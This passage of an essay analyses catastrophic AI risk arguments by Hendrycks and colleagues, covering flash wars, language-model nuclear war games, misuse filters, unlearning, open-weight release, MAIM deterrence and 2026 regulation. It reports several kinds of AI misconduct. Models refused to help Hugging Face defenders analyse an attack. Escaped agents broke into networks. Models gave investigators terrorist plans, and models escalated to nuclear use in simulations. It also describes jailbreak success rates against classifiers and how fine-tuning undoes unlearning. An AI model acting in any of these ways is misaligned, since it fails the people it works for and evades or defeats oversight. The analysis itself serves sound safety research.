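Hendrycks and colleagues' main historical case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when the early warning system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Soviets would likely have launched a counterstrike if he had passed the warning on. This is less certain than they suggest, because the leadership would still have had to order the launch. Petrov reasoned, among other things, that a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. Programmers could give a machine the same rule, but only if they thought of it beforehand, and the most dangerous false alarm may be one nobody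 has foreseen.

People are not a reliable safeguard either. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their paper with a Soviet submarine in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Its captain and political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. The two cases are better evidence for giving someone time to object than for trusting human judgment.

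The name "flash war" comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The comparison is good in one respect, because programs that each follow sensible rules can produce a disaster together. But trading algorithms buy and sell all day, whereas weapons systems are normally idle, so there are far fewer chances for a spiral to begin. Intercontinental missiles also take around half an hour to arrive, which leaves some time for the two sides to contact each other.

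Other differences make war more dangerous than the market. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped to stop the crash, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No authority can pause two armies at once, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The analogy is strongest for cyberattacks and drone swarms, which act in seconds, and weakest for nuclear forces, where a flash war would do the most harm. A limited exchange could still lead to a nuclear one, but more slowly, and people would have chances to stop it.

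States also have good reason to keep control of their weapons, because a government can't negotiate an end to a war if it can't stop the fighting. Hendrycks and colleagues answer with a story in which generals would prefer every country to automate less but don't trust their rivals to hold back. The generals phase out human control step by step until a malfunction starts a war. The story depends on a fictional technology that makes attacks faster and harder to detect, so that a country might be crippled before it could respond. Without something like it, a country whose nuclear submarines would survive a first strike has little need to retaliate within seconds.

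Those submarines are also the basis of the deterrence objection, which holds that fear of retaliation will keep the peace whatever machines are involved. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". This is a good reply when applied to the first shot. However, an accident becomes a war only if the other side responds, and a government that fears nuclear retaliation has a strong reason to check what happened before responding. Automation would matter most if it removed the opportunity to check.

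The objection that autonomous weapons can be precise is weaker against the flash war argument than against the others. An accurate weapon may spare civilians, but if its information is false, it will accurately hit the wrong target. Hendrycks and colleagues add that commanders could blame unlawful killings on their systems, which would weaken one incentive to use precise weapons well.

### Language models in war games

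Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

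At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model surrendered or made concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them against the other models, so testing it only in such games would have been misleading.

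Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report a less dramatic result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's recommendations in this group were for threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

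The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried a hypothetical, independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, 96 percent of games would include it. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows how a modest tendency toward nuclear use can make it likely over many decisions.

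Neither experiment measures how an actual military system would behave. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial, and some of his prompts told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the best move under the rules, so a launch may show only that a model is good at the game. Jensen and colleagues' more useful finding is that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

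Few of these studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues mention one that did, a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options, where the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. Overall, the evidence is a reason to distrust language models as advisers in a crisis, mainly because their advice is so inconsistent. It has little bearing on flash wars, which depend on how fast systems interact and whether people can interrupt them. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, although a model's advice could still influence those humans.

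### Extinction or defeat

Leaders might give weapons more autonomy even if they understand all these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which generals believe that doing so carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, while refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They suggest that rational actors may accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid near-certain defeat.

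Whether the gamble makes sense depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Count defeat as a loss of 1, extinction as a loss of E, and victory as no loss at all. If building the weapon rules out defeat, the expected losses are

Build: 0.10 × E

Refrain: 0.99 × 1

Building is the better choice only if E is less than 9.9. Anyone who cares about the rest of humanity, let alone future generations, would put E far higher. But a dictator who expects to be executed if defeated may consider extinction little worse than defeat, and a leader for whom E is 1 would accept any risk of extinction below 99 percent. Even a leader who considers extinction a hundred times as bad as defeat would accept a risk of just under 1 percent. The argument therefore applies even to leaders who aren't reckless, provided the risk looks small enough to them.

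The 99 percent figure is harder to believe. A country with nuclear weapons rarely faces near-certain defeat that threatens its existence, because its arsenal deters invasion. It can also negotiate or look for a safer weapon. If refraining carried only a 20 percent chance of defeat, building would make sense only if E were below 2. The Cold War is the best evidence that leaders take such gambles. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But a nuclear war in 1962 might not have caused extinction, and Kennedy's estimate doesn't show how much risk he would have accepted in advance.

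A rival can make the same calculation. If each side independently runs a 10 percent risk of causing extinction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Suppose the sides are evenly matched when both build or both refrain, and a side that builds alone wins 99 percent of the time if humanity survives. One side's expected losses are then as follows.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
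|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0.50 | 0.10E + 0.891 |
| **Build** | 0.10E + 0.009 | 0.19E + 0.405 |

When E is between 1 and about 4.9, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this trap. Between 4.9 and 5.4, a side should build only if its rival does, so mutual restraint can last if each trusts the other. Above 5.4, a side does better by not building, even if its rival has built. Hendrycks and colleagues write that all actors "would be rational to take steps to cooperate", but in the trap this is true only of steps that also bind the other side.

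The total of 19 percent also depends on the two risks being independent. If both sides relied on similar models with the same hidden flaw, their systems would tend to fail together, and the total would be closer to 10 percent. If each side's systems could set off the other's, as in a flash war, the total could be higher than 19 percent.

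## Measures proposed against weaponization and malicious use

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper proposed research rather than policy. Four of its research directions relate indirectly to weaponization.

Machine learning for cyberdefence would detect intruders and malicious programs. If fewer attacks succeed, states have less reason to launch them, fewer conflicts start, and fewer governments seek new weapons. Better security also makes AI models harder to steal. Hendrycks and Mazeika limit this work to tools that are hard to turn into weapons, excluding software that probes systems for weaknesses. The PHP case suggests that this limit is too strict, because the defenders learned how serious the flaws were from people who used AI to search for them.

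A second direction would use AI to improve political leaders' decisions in a crisis, by forecasting events and pointing out inconsistencies in their thinking. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this tentative, since the same research could speed up AI progress in general. The models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear scenarios were too inconsistent to advise leaders well. The third direction, cooperative AI, aims to build agents that reciprocate help and can escape bad equilibria such as arms races. These agents might also help restrain hostile ones.

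The fourth measure is anomaly detection, which uses software to flag unusual events. It could spot users doing weapons research, suspicious shipments of components or a new disease in hospitals. Because dangerous people are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users want to build a weapon, and a detector catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones. Someone then has to read the innocent people's conversations, which is a form of surveillance.

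Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that none of these areas "decisively solve the problem", though they expect each to make weaponization less likely or less severe.

### Access, detection and liability

The 2023 paper also proposes policies against malicious use, mainly structured access, in which a model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests. The provider can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests, keep records and revoke access. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose stricter controls on AI built for biological research and the removal of biological abilities from general-purpose models. They want better defences against any pandemic, including wastewater monitoring, protective equipment and far-range ultraviolet light.

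Leading companies had adopted some of these measures by 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it added filters to stop the model from helping with weapons of mass destruction, because it could not rule out that such help would make novices dangerously more capable. Sharma and colleagues (2025) had tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using 10,000 synthetic attempts to trick a model into answering forbidden questions. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing needed by about 24 percent.

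A 4.4 percent failure rate still leaves the filters vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through at least once. But 50 attempts from one account would also give the provider many chances to notice, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want both filters and misuse detection that withstands deliberate evasion.

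The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the biological research described in its September 2026 report. That is reasonable, but a company can report only the cases it detects. The platform operator that Anthropic banned could also turn to more permissive companies. Because the least careful provider therefore limits how well customer checks work, the case supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for regulation that holds every company to the same standard.

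Refusals can also hurt defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model as a fallback.

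Legal liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent misuse. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove negligence, so it has a reason to invest in safety and buy insurance. The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If p is the chance of a disaster, H the harm and A the company's assets, then

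Expected payment = p × min(H, A)

A company with $500 billion in assets would bear at most a twentieth of the expected cost of a possible $10 trillion pandemic. Insurance could help, but insurers need to price the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that extends strict product liability to software. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

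All these controls give somebody power over other people's use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments might respond to terrorism with intense surveillance and reserve AI for a trusted minority, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. They want to keep monitoring to the minimum necessary and put extremely dangerous systems, if they exist at all, under a democratically accountable body. They say little about how to keep that body accountable once it controls the most powerful technology. Humanity would probably recover from most terrorist attacks but not from a permanent dictatorship, so a measure that prevents many attacks could still increase existential risk if it made such a dictatorship even slightly more likely.

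### Open-weight models and defences outside the model

None of these access controls work on a model that people can download. Microsoft quickly fixed a closed model that people had used to make nude images of Taylor Swift, but nobody can impose such a fix on an open model (Princeton Engineering, 2024). Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly modified to remove safeguards (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025).

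Hendrycks and colleagues would require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before they release it openly. OpenAI took a similar approach with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained versions of the models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these versions stayed below its own threshold for high risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers and governments still had no common standard for deciding whether to release a model openly, and proposed using a risk assessment to choose among several levels of openness.

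A rule in one country would do little if developers elsewhere ignored it. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the United States and China have a converging interest in overseeing the most capable open models. China does have such an interest, since a pathogen made with a Chinese model could kill people in China. But Chinese companies also gain users and influence by releasing models openly, so they would lose more from an agreement than their American rivals would.

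Restricting closed models at least gives people time to prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models lead open ones by about six months, enough for their developers to warn of new dangers. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but a very short time to build vaccine factories or install ventilation systems.

There are also serious arguments for tolerating some risk from open models, which let outside researchers study AI and let small companies and poor countries use it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the danger of chemical and biological weapons against that of AI takeover, which its author considers the larger threat. On that view, an open release could be worthwhile despite deaths from misuse if it helped people prevent a takeover. The argument depends on open models having that effect, and they might instead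 speed up the AI race.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most defences outside the model. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, while an email filter can use the sender and the links to detect fraud. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that restricting AI to a few organizations would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that the falling cost of training would make the restrictions increasingly hard to enforce.

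Their argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. It is weaker for pandemics, where an infection can spread around the world before defenders respond. Wastewater monitoring and protective equipment would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both, so the two sides differ mainly about priorities. Until those defences exist, there is a good case for limiting access to the few abilities that could cause mass death, much stronger than the case for limiting access to AI in general.

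### Removing dangerous knowledge

Releasing a model would be less risky if it did not know how to make a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, developed this idea in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers left out the most sensitive details so that publishing the test would not help an attacker.

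They also introduced a method for unlearning, or making a trained model lose particular knowledge. The method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It minimizes

Loss = ‖h_new(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(harmless text) − h_old(harmless text)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving other abilities. The first term makes the model's processing of dangerous text close to noise, and the second keeps its processing of other text the same.

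A model called Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost about 84 percent of its advantage over guessing. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. But it also became much worse at ordinary questions about virology and computer security, which would make it less useful to doctors and security staff.

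Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned (briefly retrained) the model on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned. The model could not have relearned virology from text about something else, so the knowledge must still have been there. Unlearning of this kind may still add some protection to a hosted model, whose users cannot retrain it freely, but it gives very little to an open one.

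Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Casper, who worked on the study, put the gain from curating data at about tenfold, whereas other techniques resist a couple of hundred steps at best. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 percent of the models' original training data, so a determined group could mount a larger attack. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and an agent with internet access might find such information itself.

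*Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported in July that Anthropic and the firm AE Studio had built an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A provider could leave the knowledge on for vetted biologists and turn it off for everyone else. For open models, the switch would help only if the developer could delete the knowledge before release, since anyone with the full model could otherwise try to turn it back on.

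### From cooperation to deterrence

Removing knowledge from public models does not stop governments that want the weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues' first measure against the military race is to ask nuclear states to declare that a human must always decide whether to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. A state gives up little by making such a declaration, and it rules out the most dangerous form of automation, but rivals can't inspect the state's software to confirm that it complies. The declaration also still allows AI in the warning systems that the human relies on.

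"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also calls for AI-assisted cyberdefence and for international agreements with verification and enforcement. Verification would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missiles, a drone that needs a human's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't. The UN conference of November 2026 did not agree to negotiate binding rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is a joint public project to develop advanced AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Countries that jointly own a system have less reason to race to build it. CERN's members lose nothing by sharing their discoveries, which have little direct military use, but members of an AI project could use the shared results to build weapons. The project would also concentrate power to an extreme degree. The United States and China have not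 started such a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also make cloud companies liable for rogue agents running on their hardware, whether someone released the agents or they escaped. This would give the companies a reason to find the agents and shut them down, though Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it fails if agents can evade the monitoring. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that escaped agents from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of company and government networks in 2026. Liability for cloud companies would do little about an agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked private computers.

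For the worst emergencies, Hendrycks and his coauthors propose a symmetric international off-switch, which would deactivate AI systems around the world so that no country gains by pressing it. Governments have not built such a switch, and it is hard to decide who may press it. If any country could press it alone, that country could halt everyone else's economy, perhaps because of a false alarm. If all countries had to agree, one could block the shutdown while a rogue system spreads.

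By 2025 Hendrycks had moved towards a strategy that requires less trust. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend clear warnings about escalation, inspections, and data centres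 far from cities.

Deterrence does not work on terrorists who are willing to die, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would protect their models from theft, and safeguards would block dangerous requests. These measures build on the access controls proposed in 2023. The third part of the strategy is competitiveness, which includes making chips outside Taiwan.

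Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned it in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, and Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state that relies on MAIM has to strike first, on the basis of an estimate. Let q be the chance that a rival's project would lead to domination or disaster, D the loss if it did, and S the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage pays when

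q × D > S

If D, the harm a state expects from a rival's superintelligence, is 100 and S, the harm it expects from attacking the project, is 5, the state should attack any project with more than a 5 percent chance of success. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. The threshold falls as fear of superintelligence grows, so the strategy could cause the kind of mistaken war that Hendrycks warned about in 2023.

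Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states have many ways to spy on large AI projects and do not need perfect information to deter one another. Huge data centres are hard to hide, but satellites cannot detect a software breakthrough. They also argued that the alternatives are worse. This is persuasive when the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less so when it is verified limits, which would need much of the same monitoring and carry less risk of war. Inspections are probably the most valuable part of the strategy, because they would make both deterrence and an agreement safer.

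### Rules in late 2026 and the failures they would catch

Most of the safeguards in use are voluntary or cover only some dangers. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their hacking abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main laboratories to test for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August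 2026, but the Act does not cover military AI.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, can be used to check these rules against plausible failures. Casper and his co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to an attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical one. They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so the predictions are much easier to test than the claims of 2022 and 2023.

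Casper told Pazzanese that the attackers will probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. This prediction excludes little besides well-protected closed models, but it is useful for judging the rules. Testing before release could reveal weak safeguards in a closed model, if the developer takes part and acts on the results. A developer of an open-weight model outside the EU can avoid even the Act's requirements by not offering the model there, and Europeans could still download a copy. Data filtering would help in that case only if the developer chose to do it.

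Conventional attacks are a larger gap. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the power grid. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told her they had begun using AI years earlier. A viable plan does not prove uplift, since people planned bombings long before chatbots. But the Combating Terrorism Center found that no systematic tests were planned of how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism, so governments have little idea how large the uplift is.

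Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI laboratories to give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to mandatory data collection, surveillance and limits on distributing models. A bombing that killed 60 people would not threaten humanity's future, but the reaction to it could concentrate power in the way Hendrycks and colleagues feared.
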